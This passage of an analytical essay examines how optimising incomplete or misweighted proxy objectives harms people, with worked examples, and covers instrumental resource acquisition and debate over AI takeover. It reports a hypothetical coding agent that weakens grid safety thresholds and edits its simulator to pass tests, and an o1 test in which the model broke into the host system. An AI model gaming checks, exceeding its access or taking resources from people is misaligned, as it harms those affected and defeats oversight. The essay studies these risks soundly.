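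Theorem 1 also depends on the robot maximizing its proxy. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* accepts that Russell's remark is probably true of systems that push some variables to unusual values, but suggests that it might not hold if those variables only had to take plausible values. Suppose the designers told the recommender to bring the proxy to 10 and stop. It could stop at (5, 5, 5, 5), which is worth 20, or at (10, 0, 0, 0), which is worth 10. Both states meet the target, so the recommender could choose the better one but has no reason to.

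### Holding the omitted attributes fixed

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. In the first, the robot must keep every attribute omitted from its proxy at its starting level. The designer sets the proxy equal to the value people get when those attributes stay at those levels. Any gain in the proxy is then an equal gain for people.

This remedy prevents the harm, but it can also prevent the benefit. From (1, 1, 7, 7), diversity and well-being use 98 of the budget's 100 units. With the remaining 2 units, the recommender can't do better than revenue of 1 and quality of 1, so it changes nothing, and the trade that raised total value from 16 to 20 is ruled out. If the recommender started at (1, 1, 6, 6), it could use the spare budget to raise revenue and quality to 3.74 each, and total value would rise from 14 to 19.5.

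The designers no longer have to write well-being into the proxy, but someone or something still has to detect whether well-being is changing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to be hard, because the omitted attributes are presumably numerous and some are unknown. In early work on the problem, researchers try to limit a system's overall effect on the world, which avoids the need for a complete list of attributes.

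Even with perfect measurement, keeping everything constant may be the wrong goal. A NeurIPS reviewer gives the example of a growing tree whose height isn't in the proxy. To keep the height fixed, the robot would have to keep cutting the tree. Some earlier work that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite compares the world with how it would have been without the AI. That standard would let the tree grow, but it replaces a measurement with a prediction about a world nobody can observe.

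### Changing the proxy as the world changes

In the second remedy, a person checks the state of the world at regular intervals and either gives the robot a new proxy or turns it off. This isn't enough by itself, because between two checks a badly behaved robot could destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the person has to plan for the worst possible robot, the best choice is to turn it off immediately.

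They therefore assume an efficient robot, which changes attributes no more than its proxy gain requires. It may lower diversity to make room for revenue, but only as much as necessary. Theorem 3 then gives a rule for choosing the proxy, which is to include the J attributes with the highest sensitivities. Any gain in this proxy is also a gain for people, as long as the state stays close enough to where it was when the person chose the proxy. The paper's supplement, *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), describes the proxy attributes as the ones people want to move resources into, and the omitted attributes as the ones they want to take resources from.

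In the recommender with squares, an attribute's sensitivity is 1/(2s). At (1, 1, 7, 7), revenue and quality have sensitivities of 0.5, compared with 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the designers' proxy was initially the right one. At (6, 6, 3.74, 3.74), diversity and well-being have the higher sensitivities, and the person should already have switched to them. The person has to check often enough, relative to the robot's speed, to catch this change, and the robot must not interfere with the checks.

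The guarantee can stop holding early. Suppose the recommender starts at (1, 1, 1, 9.85), worth 12.8, and the proxy can include two attributes. The first three attributes have the same sensitivity, so no two stand out. If the person chooses revenue and quality, the robot might increase them by reducing diversity, which is just as valuable. Total value could then stay at 12.8, even though 20 is possible.

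Combining the two remedies solves this problem in the model. The person puts the most sensitive attribute and the least sensitive one into the proxy, and the robot holds the rest fixed. From (1, 1, 1, 9.85), the proxy would first contain revenue and well-being, and the robot would move both to 7. Pairing revenue with quality would then bring both to 5, and pairing diversity with well-being would bring those two to 5 as well. Total value would rise from 12.8 to 16, then 18, then 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this procedure converges to the best feasible state if U is concave, C is convex, and the earlier compactness condition holds.

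To follow the procedure, people must know each attribute's marginal value and how much room it uses. In the recommender, both depend on the attribute's current level, so the designers would have to measure well-being, which they left out because it was hard to measure. The reviewer who raised the growing tree also objected that people who knew U could make it the robot's objective. Neth makes a similar objection.

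This objection is convincing when the obstacle is measuring the attributes, but weaker when the obstacle is how many of them a designer can build into the proxy. For example, a platform might be able to survey its users every month to find out what they most lack, but not predict the survey answers for each post. It could still use the surveys to decide which attributes its ranking should emphasize next.

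Neth suggests a less demanding procedure, in which people optimize the best proxy they can devise, stop when things start getting worse overall, and then look for a better proxy. On the path from (1, 1, 7, 7), this would mean stopping near (5, 5, 5, 5). No one has to measure each attribute or its sensitivity, but people still have to notice the decline in time and recognize that the system caused it. If well-being responds to the feed with a delay, total value could appear to be rising long after the recommender has passed the best state.

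Another response is to put all four attributes in the proxy, which ends the neglect but leaves the question of how to weight them. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to proxies that increase with every attribute people care about but may trade them off wrongly. Fully optimizing such a proxy always leads toward the Pareto frontier, but for any point on the frontier, including the one people like least, some such proxy leads there. The paper's example is an AI system that runs a restaurant and cares about the number of meals and customer satisfaction, yet gives up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals.

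For the recommender, moderate mistakes in the weights reduce total value only slightly. If the proxy counts revenue and quality twice as heavily as diversity and well-being, total value ends at 19.0, close to the best possible 20. But if it counts revenue a hundred times as heavily as each of the others, total value ends at 10.3, which is worse than leaving out diversity and well-being. Cross and colleagues prove that such harmful proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce one.

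## When the lowest value of an omitted attribute does harm

The recommender in the previous section ended with diversity and well-being at zero, and people were worse off than when it started. But driving an omitted attribute to its lowest value doesn't always make people worse off. Suppose a proxy scores attribute y and omits attribute x. Their sum can't exceed 5, neither can fall below zero, and people value a state at x + 2y. Maximizing the proxy sets x to its lowest value, 0, and y to 5. This outcome is worth 10, the highest value possible.

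Neth uses an example like this to ask what else must be true for optimizing an incomplete proxy to do harm. That depends on how low the omitted attribute can go and how good the starting state was.

### Happiness and beauty

In Neth's main example, a state of the world contains some happiness, x, and some beauty, y, and people value the sum. Neither can fall below zero, and only states with 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20 are feasible. Each further unit of happiness uses twice as much of the 20 as the one before. The best feasible state has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64.

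Beauty is hard to measure, so the agent maximizes happiness alone. This leaves no beauty and a happiness of about 4.25, which is also the total. People lose about 1.75 if happiness and beauty both started at 3, for a total of 6, but gain about 0.25 if both started at 2, for a total of 4.

Neth assumes nothing about the route. The table shows one possible route from (3, 3), on which the agent lowers beauty only when it cannot raise happiness any other way.

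| Happiness | Beauty | Room used, of 20 | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 16 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 20 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 20 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 20 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 20 | 4.25 |

From (2, 2), the same agent could raise happiness to 4 without changing beauty, which would raise the total from 4 to 6. The total would then fall to 4.25, as in the last rows of the table. Someone who compared only the first and last states would see a small improvement and miss the much larger one that the agent had given up.

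### Two objections to the compactness condition

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee of unlimited loss requires compactness, meaning that the states that satisfy the constraint and are worth at least some amount u must not extend forever in any direction. Neth argues that this condition is too weak in one way and too strong in another as an explanation of why proxies do harm.

Compactness is too weak a condition to guarantee harm, because the omitted attribute's lowest possible value must also be low enough. The world of happiness and beauty satisfies compactness, yet an agent that starts at (2, 2) leaves people better off because beauty can't fall below zero. The next table varies that lowest value and keeps everything else the same.

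| Lowest possible beauty | Final happiness | Final total | Change from (3, 3) | Change from (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 | +2 |
| 1 | 4.17 | 5.17 | −0.83 | +1.17 |
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 | −1.75 | +0.25 |
| −1 | 4.29 | 3.29 | −2.71 | −0.71 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 | −11.68 | −9.68 |

Beauty ends at its floor in every row, but the result ranges from a gain of 2 to a loss of almost 12. So to predict harm, we need to know both that the attribute will reach its floor and where that floor is.

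The compactness condition is too strong because it excludes every value function that has a lower limit. If no state can be worth less than zero, then every state that satisfies the constraint is worth at least zero. The condition ignores the floors on attributes, so these states include one with a beauty of minus a million. The set of these states is unbounded, so it isn't compact.

Harm can also occur when value has a lower limit. Neth's example replaces the total, x + y, with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which always lies between 0 and 1. The order of the states and the agent's behavior stay the same. Starting from (3, 3), value falls from 0.998 to 0.986, so people are still worse off, although compactness fails. Neth adds that value functions without limits cause other problems in decisions under uncertainty.

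Theorem 2 is about unlimited losses, which people can't suffer if their value function has a lower limit. This second objection therefore doesn't show a fault in the theorem. But a theory of why proxies do harm should also cover limited losses.

### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth proposes two conditions that do cover them. The first, Minimal Balance, holds if every feasible state that is best for people has at least one omitted attribute above its floor. Theorem 1 puts all the omitted attributes at their floors, so under this condition the final state can't be a best one. The world of happiness and beauty satisfies the condition because its best state has a beauty of 3.32, but the opening example doesn't, because its best state has x = 0.

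Neth defends Minimal Balance by comparing the attributes to people bargaining over a fixed stock of resources. A good settlement would surely give something to at least one of the people the proxy leaves out. The comparison is persuasive when the proxy omits something important, but less so when it omits only minor attributes.

Minimal Balance compares the final state with the best one. It holds for an agent that starts at (2, 2), even though that agent improves matters slightly. The second condition, Actual Balance, compares the final state with the present one. It holds if some omitted attribute is now above its floor and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the present state. Full optimization of the proxy must then leave people worse off than now. In the world of happiness and beauty, the best state without beauty is worth 4.25, so Actual Balance holds for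 any starting state worth more than that.

Neth also gives the example of an academic department that judges its research by the number of papers. The department might reasonably accept slightly less significant papers in exchange for many more of them. Actual Balance holds if no feasible number of papers of the lowest significance would be as good as the department's current research.

Given Theorem 1, Actual Balance nearly assumes the conclusion it supports. The condition is that an attribute's lowest value would be worse than the present, and the theorem shows that the attribute will reach that value. The condition is still useful because people can judge whether it holds without estimating what each attribute is worth at the margin. They can ask whether they would accept any feasible world in which the attribute was as bad as it could be.

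Actual Balance is stricter than it needs to be when a proxy omits several attributes. The recommender started at (1, 1, 7, 7), worth 16. With well-being at zero and the other three attributes at 5.77, the total would be 17.3, so well-being doesn't meet the condition. Neither does diversity, for the same reason. Yet the total fell to 14.1, because the recommender drove both to zero. It would be enough to require that every feasible state with all the omitted attributes at their lowest values be worse than the present state, and the recommender meets this weaker condition.

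Neth's conditions also need less information about what people value.

| Condition | What it implies about full optimization | What people must be able to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Compactness | Loss has no limit if floors are low enough | How differences in value compare in size |
| Actual Balance | The end is worse than the start | Which of two states is better |
| Minimal Balance | The end is worse than the best state | Which states are best |

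Multiplying every value by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't affect compactness, but squeezing the values into the range from 0 to 1 can destroy it. Actual Balance still holds after any change that keeps the states in the same order, and Minimal Balance still holds after any change that keeps the same states at the top. Someone who doubts that numbers can measure value precisely can therefore accept either of Neth's conditions.

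The two conditions don't show how large a loss is, so Neth defines two measures that do, though they again require a numerical scale. Ideal proxy loss is the value of the best state minus the value of the final one, which is 2.40 in the example. Actual proxy loss is the value of the starting state minus the value of the final one, which is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25 from (2, 2). If measuring beauty properly and optimizing the true total used up 2 units of value, it would still be worth doing, because the ideal loss is larger than that.

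Like Theorem 1, these conditions concern only the long run, so the true value might fall immediately or only after a long period of improvement. Other influences on the world could stop the agent from driving an attribute to its lowest value. Neth still thinks it would be foolish to rely on our dying before the proxy fails.

### Improvements that free up resources

All these results use Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's assumption that raising any attribute uses up some of the available room. On the forum LessWrong, vojtakovarik objects that this assumption almost never holds and that the main results depend on it (*vojtakovarik s shortform*). In vojtakovarik's example, two neighbors spend a month plotting to burn down each other's houses, then do so. If they had dropped the idea, both would have better houses and would have saved effort. The model excludes this possibility, because a state with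 two better houses must use more room.

The objection is right that the model excludes improvements that save resources, but the model allows improvements for everyone while some resources are unused. From (2, 2), happiness and beauty can both rise to 3.32. vojtakovarik accepts that an agent with different goals could gain only at people's expense once every resource was used perfectly, but argues that the world is very far from that point. The criticism therefore matters most for predictions about the near future. The small rise in daily use of X under less polarizing rankings may be an example of a joint improvement.

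One reply to vojtakovarik defends the assumption on physical grounds. Computation uses energy and most goals benefit from more computation, so better states should require more energy, although the amount may rise slowly enough for everyone to gain. This argument shows at most that achieving more takes some energy, not that every attribute people care about does. For example, making a feed kinder need not take more computation than making it crueler.

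### A restaurant agent with the wrong weights

A proxy can include everything people care about and still do harm if its weights are wrong. Neth mentions such proxies but concentrates on incomplete ones. Cross and colleagues study them with the restaurant agent from the previous section. The agent has accurate data on both meals and customer satisfaction, but its budget is fixed, so buying better ingredients to please customers leaves money for fewer meals.

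Let U(s) be the value people place on a state s, where U is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. A *tradeoff proxy* is another function, V(s), that is continuous and strictly increasing in the same attributes. Under both functions, more of any attribute is better if the others stay the same, but the functions may differ in how much of one attribute is worth giving up for another. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) calls this error "misweighting". Its example is a traffic controller that should keep commutes short while limiting acceleration, which increases carbon emissions.

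Suppose the restaurant can reach any combination of meals, m, and satisfaction, c, where neither is negative and m² + c² ≤ 100. People value m + c.

| Proxy | Meals | Satisfaction | Value to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| m + c | 7.07 | 7.07 | 14.1 |
| 2m + c | 8.94 | 4.47 | 13.4 |
| 5m + c | 9.81 | 1.96 | 11.8 |
| 10m + c | 9.95 | 1.00 | 10.9 |
| m + c²/40 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The last proxy rises with satisfaction over the whole feasible range, yet the agent that maximizes it sets satisfaction to 0. Raising satisfaction from 0 to 1 would add 0.025 to the proxy but lose 0.05 in meals, and larger increases would also lose more than they added.

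### The worst point on the Pareto frontier

Cross and colleagues call a proxy η-catastrophic if maximizing it eventually brings the expected value to people down to η or lower, wherever the agent starts and however it optimizes. η can be any number below the highest feasible value, so the outcome need not be a catastrophe in the ordinary sense. They prove in Theorem 6.1 that if the set of feasible states is bounded, an η-catastrophic tradeoff proxy exists exactly when some point on the Pareto frontier is worth η or less.

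The restaurant's frontier is the quarter circle from (10, 0) to (0, 10). Its two ends are its least valuable points, each worth 10. So some tradeoff proxy lowers people's value to 10, and none can lower it further.

Half of the proof shows that if every point on the frontier is worth more than η, no tradeoff proxy can be η-catastrophic. If the agent stopped at a point below the frontier, some other feasible point would be at least as good on every attribute and better on one. Every tradeoff proxy would score that point higher, so the agent would not have finished optimizing. Full optimization therefore leads to the frontier.

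The other half requires showing that, for any frontier point s\*, there is a tradeoff proxy whose only maximum is at s\*. One function that almost works scores each state by the smallest of the differences sᵢ − s\*ᵢ. The score is zero at s\* and negative at every other feasible state, because each of those states falls short of s\* on at least one attribute. Otherwise s\* would not be on the frontier. The function's one fault is that raising an attribute other than the one with the smallest difference leaves the score unchanged, whereas a tradeoff proxy must rise with every attribute. Cross and colleagues give a longer construction that removes this fault and keeps the single maximum at s\*.

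The shape of the frontier determines how large an error in the weights must be to matter. On the quarter circle, counting meals 1 percent too heavily makes almost no difference. But if the frontier is the straight line m + c = 10 and people value √m + √c, they prefer an even split, worth 4.47, while maximizing a proxy of 1.01m + c gives (10, 0), worth 3.16. As with the contractor's one-cent bonus, a tiny difference in reward moves everything to one task because the two tasks trade off at a constant rate.

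If one feasible point is best on every attribute, no tradeoff proxy does harm. Suppose the restaurant can reach at most 10 on meals and 10 on satisfaction, and its budget is large enough to reach both at once. Every other feasible point is lower than (10, 10) on at least one attribute and higher on none, so the frontier consists of (10, 10) alone. Maximizing any tradeoff proxy, however lopsided its weights, leads to that point, as does maximizing U. More money would add nothing, so the budget's shadow price is zero. Cross and colleagues call feasible regions with no harmful tradeoff proxies "sturdy" and consider them unnatural.

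An incomplete proxy provides no such protection. If the agent cared only about meals, it would serve 10 and have no reason to please anyone, even though it could do so without serving fewer meals. Conflict between attributes and omission from the proxy can therefore each cause a loss without the other.

Cross and colleagues also ask when a tradeoff proxy could lead to the worst feasible state. This is impossible for the restaurant, because every tradeoff proxy ranks some meals or some satisfaction above none of either. It becomes possible only if some feasible point neither beats nor is beaten by any other, where beating means being at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. Their example is a rhombus in which one corner combines the most of one attribute with the least of the other. If people care mainly about the second attribute and the proxy gives most weight to the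 first, the agent ends at the corner people like least. Cross and colleagues describe such regions as "not terribly natural".

### Omitting an attribute or giving it too little weight

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a state where an incomplete proxy settles leaves no slack in the constraint, so it is on the Pareto frontier. If the feasible set is bounded, Theorem 6.1 implies that some tradeoff proxy leads to an outcome just as bad. A proxy that includes every attribute therefore isn't guaranteed to do better than one that leaves some out.

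In the world of happiness and beauty, if neither attribute can fall below zero, a proxy that counts happiness 19 times as heavily as beauty ends at (4.25, 0), the same point as a proxy for happiness alone. The two proxies end at different points when beauty can fall below zero.

| Proxy | Final total if beauty can fall to 0 | Final total if beauty can fall to −10 |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness + beauty | 6.64 | 6.64 |
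| 19 × happiness + beauty | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| 100 × happiness + beauty | 4.25 | 1.97 |
| Happiness only | 4.25 | −5.68 |

An agent maximizing the second proxy stops at zero beauty even without a floor there, because giving up a little more beauty would gain only one-nineteenth as much happiness, which would no longer raise the proxy. An agent that ignores beauty keeps giving it up however little happiness it gains. Giving an attribute even a small weight can therefore prevent the worst losses when its floor is very low. This protection depends on the frontier being curved. On a straight frontier, an attribute with slightly too little weight can fall as far as one with no weight.

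### How likely a harmful proxy is

Cross and colleagues prove only that harmful tradeoff proxies exist. Estimating how likely they are would require a probability distribution over the proxies that training might produce. One could treat simpler proxies as more likely, since trained models seem to favor simple functions, but simplicity depends on the language used to describe a function. Cross and colleagues point out that choosing the right language can make any given function as probable or improbable as one likes.

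A proxy that is nearly right everywhere can't do much harm. If its score never differs from the true value by more than ε at any feasible state, then the state with the highest score has a true value within 2ε of the best possible. This is because that state scores at least as high as the truly best state, and each of the two scores is off by at most ε. Under the restaurant's worst proxy, the chosen state falls 4.1 short of the best possible value, so the proxy's score must be off by at least 2 at some feasible state.

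However, a developer who tests a proxy on sampled outcomes could miss that error. Cross and colleagues give the example of an agent that sets two railroad switches. People rate the four settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where the last causes a crash. A proxy can match their ratings on the first three and still give the crash a 1. They also prove a version for continuous worlds. Suppose a proxy passes a test only if it differs noticeably from the true value on no more than a tiny fraction of sampled states. However strict the test, some proxy passes it and still has its maximum at a state people consider the worst, because the error can be a narrow spike. They acknowledge that the proxy they construct isn't very natural, and they expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to serve people well.

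Milder errors in weighting can also do significant harm, as in the earlier glucose simulation, where the proxy gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. But researchers chose that proxy to study bad behavior, so the result doesn't show how often developers would make such a mistake.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) address likelihood by asking how much information about people's preferences a proxy needs to be safe. Their definition of harm, like Actual Balance, uses a baseline close to the present. This is the best result an agent could expect if it knew nothing about its environment or people's preferences. An untrained robot, for instance, will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A catastrophe is a result below a threshold between this baseline and what a highly capable agent would achieve by optimizing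 an arbitrary goal.

One example of the danger is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electrical grid. Its proxy measures the number of outages and whether the code passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then alters the simulator so the code still passes. This leaves the grid less safe than if the agent had done nothing.

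Their main theorem gives a minimum number of bits of information, which is roughly

(threshold × bits needed to identify one safe outcome) / p.

Here p is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. The designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes the agent will be able to reach, so the proxy has to specify many safe ones, and it needs more bits as p shrinks. If specifying one outcome takes 1,000 bits, the threshold is 0.5 and p is one in a million, the proxy needs about 500 million bits. For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that the proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

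The theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so that learning how good one is reveals nothing about any other. That isn't true of the restaurant, where knowing that people prefer more meals at the same level of satisfaction is enough to rank many pairs of outcomes. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which outcomes form groups of equal value, and argue that the number of bits would probably remain enormous, but this version still assumes that the groups' values are independent. The bound therefore doesn't apply directly to tradeoff proxies, which by definition already contain a lot of information about what people want.

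A proxy with very little information can still be useful to a weaker optimizer. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a tiny amount of information is enough for some proxy to beat the baseline. This holds if some of the baseline policies sometimes turn out better than others and a KL penalty keeps the agent close enough to those policies.

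## An agent that needs resources other people use

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that raising any attribute leaves less room for another. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) examine how such a conflict could arise. Their agent needs resources such as energy, land or materials, some of which are in a place where people live. The agent's goal may have nothing to do with that place, and they ask when the agent would leave the place alone.

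They wanted to formalize instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources, because these help achieve almost any final goal.

### The theorem about indifferent agents

In the model, the world consists of regions, each in some state. At every step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and acts in each. The resources it allocates to a region determine which actions are possible there. An action can change the region's state and can use up resources, return them or produce new ones. The agent's utility is a sum of terms, one for each region's final state, and it carries out the best plan available.

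An agent is indifferent to a region if every state of that region gives it the same utility. It then acts there only to get resources for use elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a series of actions a "cheap lunch" if it gives back all the resources it uses and yields something extra. One example is building solar panels, which eventually generate more energy than it took to make them.

Let u be the best result the agent can get across all the other regions without taking anything from region i. Suppose region i has a cheap lunch that needs only resources the agent has to spare, and that its yield would let the agent do better than u elsewhere. By Theorem 2, if the agent is indifferent to region i, every optimal plan takes resources from it. A plan that takes nothing from region i can't beat u elsewhere, and because the agent is indifferent to region i, nothing that happens there can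 make up the difference.

Theorem 3 covers an agent that does care about the region. Let Δ be the difference in utility between the region's best and worst states. If the gain elsewhere is larger than Δ, every optimal plan still takes resources from the region, since the gain would outweigh even a fall from the best state to the worst.

An agent might leave the region alone if taking its resources uses up as much as they yield, if more resources wouldn't improve its results elsewhere, or if it cares enough about the region. When extra resources wouldn't help the agent but taking them uses up nothing, taking them and leaving them are equally good, and Theorem 1 shows that some optimal plans take them.

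In these theorems, "taking resources" means performing at least one action that produces something new for the agent, so building a single solar panel in an empty desert would count. The theorems don't show how much the agent takes or whether anyone is worse off.

### A workshop and a village

Suppose an agent fires bricks in a workshop, using one log for each brick. It has 20 logs. A nearby village has 10 logs, and the villagers need 6 of them to survive the winter. The agent burns one log for every two it fetches from the village, so each village log is worth half a brick to it.

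| What the agent wants | Village logs taken | Bricks | Logs left in the village |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many bricks as possible | 10 | 25 | 0 |
| 22 bricks | 4 | 22 | 6 |
| 20 bricks | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| Many bricks, but a log left in the village counts as 0.4 bricks | 10 | 25 | 0 |
| Many bricks, but a log left in the village counts as 0.6 bricks | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| Many bricks, but the villagers' survival counts as 4 bricks | 4 | 22 | 6 |

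The agent that wants exactly 20 bricks has no use for more logs, so their shadow price is zero, just as the shadow price of compute is zero when some is left over. The agent would do equally well if it took a few more logs, but it has no reason to.

The village's logs are worth 5 bricks in total. When the villagers' survival counts as 4 bricks, Δ is 4, so Theorem 3 requires the agent to take something. It takes 4 logs and leaves the 6 the villagers need, because those would yield only 3 more bricks. An agent can therefore satisfy the theorem without ruining anyone.

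Displacement occurs when the agent cares about both bricks and the village. Suppose a log left in the village counts as 0.6. If the value of a brick rises from 1 to 1.3, each village log becomes worth 0.65 to the agent for making bricks, so it takes all ten. An agent that cares only about bricks takes all ten whenever a brick has any value above zero.

Even if an agent cares about a region, people may not like what it does there. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's example, each region is a string of zeros and ones. The agent prefers ones, and it can burn a digit for energy or spend energy to flip one. If it is indifferent to a region and has enough zeros to flip elsewhere, it burns all or all but one of that region's digits. If it values the region, it turns zeros into ones or burns them until at most one zero remains. People who cared about the original pattern would probably lose it either way.

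### Smoke from the kiln

The workshop could also harm the village through a by-product of making bricks, if smoke from the kiln drifts over the houses. Unlike the competition for logs, this harm doesn't depend on scarcity. If the agent had an unlimited forest of its own, it wouldn't need the village's logs, but it would fire more bricks and produce more smoke.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model leaves out by-products. What happens in a region depends only on that region's state and the agent's actions there, so activity in one region can affect another only through the agent's stock of resources. The village would therefore count as untouched even if smoke from another region filled it.

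An economist might reasonably describe clean air as scarce too, since the kiln and the villagers can't both use it. But while more fuel can end the competition for logs, dealing with the smoke requires a filter or a kiln somewhere else.

Suppose installing a filter uses one log. An agent that wants as many bricks as possible won't install it, because it would then make one brick fewer. An agent that wants 20 bricks and has 21 logs could install it and still make all 20, but it has no reason to, which is neglect. A goal that the agent can fully achieve limits the smoke to what 20 bricks produce, but the agent still won't install the filter unless it has some other reason to, and a little concern for the villagers would be enough.

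### Why a large supply may not protect people

Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that a powerful AI system would have reason to take Earth's resources if it would gain more from them than it would use up in taking them, however much there is elsewhere. They are responding to the common objection that such a system would not need Earth because the rest of the universe has so much more energy. By their figures, a square meter of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds about 100 million joules in plants and other living things. Similarly, an agent that wanted as many bricks as possible would take the village's 10 logs even if it already had 2,000.

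Eliezer Yudkowsky quantifies this in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), with which Benson-Tilsen and Soares were also affiliated. He imagines an AI system far more capable than people that surrounds the Sun with energy collectors, forming a Dyson sphere. Earth would get no sunlight unless the system left a gap.

Earth has a radius r of about 6.4 million meters and is at a distance d of about 150 billion meters from the Sun. The fraction of the Sun's output that reaches it is its cross-section divided by the area of a sphere at that distance:

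πr² / 4πd² = r² / 4d² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky compares asking for that share to asking Bernard Arnault, who had about $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but that gives him no reason to hand it over. Similarly, an agent using the Sun's energy would lose very little by sparing Earth, but if it is indifferent to us, the small loss gives it no motive to do so.

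To buy their sunlight, people would have to use it to make something worth more to the agent than whatever the agent could make from the same light. Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that they could. Under this economic principle, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, trade in hot dogs and buns saves the more productive country 1 hour of work out of 26 and the less productive one 5 out of 50. But the calculation assumes that both countries go on existing. Horses could still do useful work after the car arrived, yet it wasn't always worth feeding them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares likewise conclude that their agent cooperates only while it gains more by doing so than by taking resources by force.

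### How much concern would be enough

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that if sparing people takes almost none of an agent's resources, even slight concern for them would be enough reason to do it. What matters then is whether the agent has any such concern. Humans, our only example of highly intelligent agents, spend much more than a millionth of their resources on protecting weaker creatures. Christiano sees little basis for confidence that AI systems would care a million times less than humans do.

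Yudkowsky accepts that keeping people alive would take relatively little energy. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need 800 gigawatts, a tiny fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth. An agent that wanted to keep people alive could easily do so. But he denies that developers know how to make an agent want this, and adds that if they did, the size of the solar system wouldn't matter.

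The amount of concern required depends on how much the agent still gains from more energy. Suppose its goal is worth xᵏ when it has a share x of the Sun's output, and sparing Earth is worth w to it. If the gap in the collectors is the only cost, the agent spares Earth when

w > 1 − (1 − 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰)ᵏ ≈ k × 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

With k = 1, every unit of energy is equally useful, and the agent's concern, w, must be at least one part in 2.2 billion of what the whole Sun is worth to it. With k = ½, extra energy is less useful, and half that value of w is enough. If the agent can achieve its goal completely without Earth's share, any w above zero is enough.

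An agent that built as fast as possible could make Earth uninhabitable with heat and pollution long before it finished a Dyson sphere. Christiano considers this more important and more plausible than the loss of sunlight, and he guesses that avoiding this damage would delay the agent by about a month.

A month's delay would matter little to a patient agent. But if the agent values results 5 percent less for each year it has to wait, a month's delay reduces the value of everything it gets by about 0.4 percent, roughly nine million times the loss from the missed sunlight. An AI system at war with a rival might lose far more from the delay. Christiano therefore doesn't regard people as safe. He has estimated that an AI takeover would have about a 50 percent chance of killing billions of people, and thinks conflict is a more likely cause than complete indifference.

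In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares gives another possible reason for a superintelligent system to harm people, which is that the people who built it could build a second one that might threaten it. Soares argues that taking humanity apart would probably be easier than making everything the first system builds robust against a rival. An agent could have this motive even if it already had all the energy and other resources it wanted. But a system that could enclose the Sun could presumably spare the resources to watch over people, and Christiano expects the amount needed to be negligible for a very powerful system.

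The two sides also disagree about what an agent with slight concern for humans would do. Soares suspects that an agent with a little concern for something like humans would reshape them to suit its preferences, much as the agent that valued a region turned the region's zeros into ones. Christiano replies that someone who is trying to help others, and learns that they hate the proposed help, would normally try something else. If Soares is right, it isn't enough that keeping people as they are would take few resources, because the agent may prefer to use those resources on its own version of them.

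### Goals that can be satisfied

Yudkowsky's argument also requires an agent that wants all the sunlight, not just a few gigawatts of it. His simplest reason to expect such an agent is commercial. If a company built an AI system that took one solar panel into the woods and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build another.

He also cites a security test of OpenAI's o1 model, which had to break into a server and retrieve a hidden piece of text. A bug in the test had kept the server from starting, but the model found a way into the system that ran the test, started a new copy of the server and had it print the text. Yudkowsky takes this as a sign that training on hard problems produces systems that don't give up easily. That seems right, but the goal was limited to one piece of text. The unusual lengths the model went to aren't evidence that it would have sought more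 after getting it.

A more theoretical argument is that training may give an agent a hundred different goals, at least one of which could always benefit from a little more energy. One such goal is enough to make the agent want all of the Sun's energy. But Christiano argues from the same premise that the more varied an agent's preferences are, the more likely they are to include some concern for people. Even a small concern could still save Earth, because sparing it would take so little of the Sun's energy. The argument is therefore a better reason to expect a Dyson sphere than to expect one with no gap for Earth's sunlight.

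An agent with a limited goal can still have some use for extra resources if success is uncertain. Suppose the agent in the workshop wants 20 sound bricks and each brick has a 1 percent chance of cracking. It can replace a cracked brick if it has extra fuel, and the fuel for each spare brick takes two logs from the village.

| Village logs taken | Spare bricks it can fire | Chance of 20 sound bricks (%) |
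|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 81.8 |
| 2 | 1 | 98.1 |
| 4 | 2 | 99.87 |
| 6 | 3 | 99.99 |

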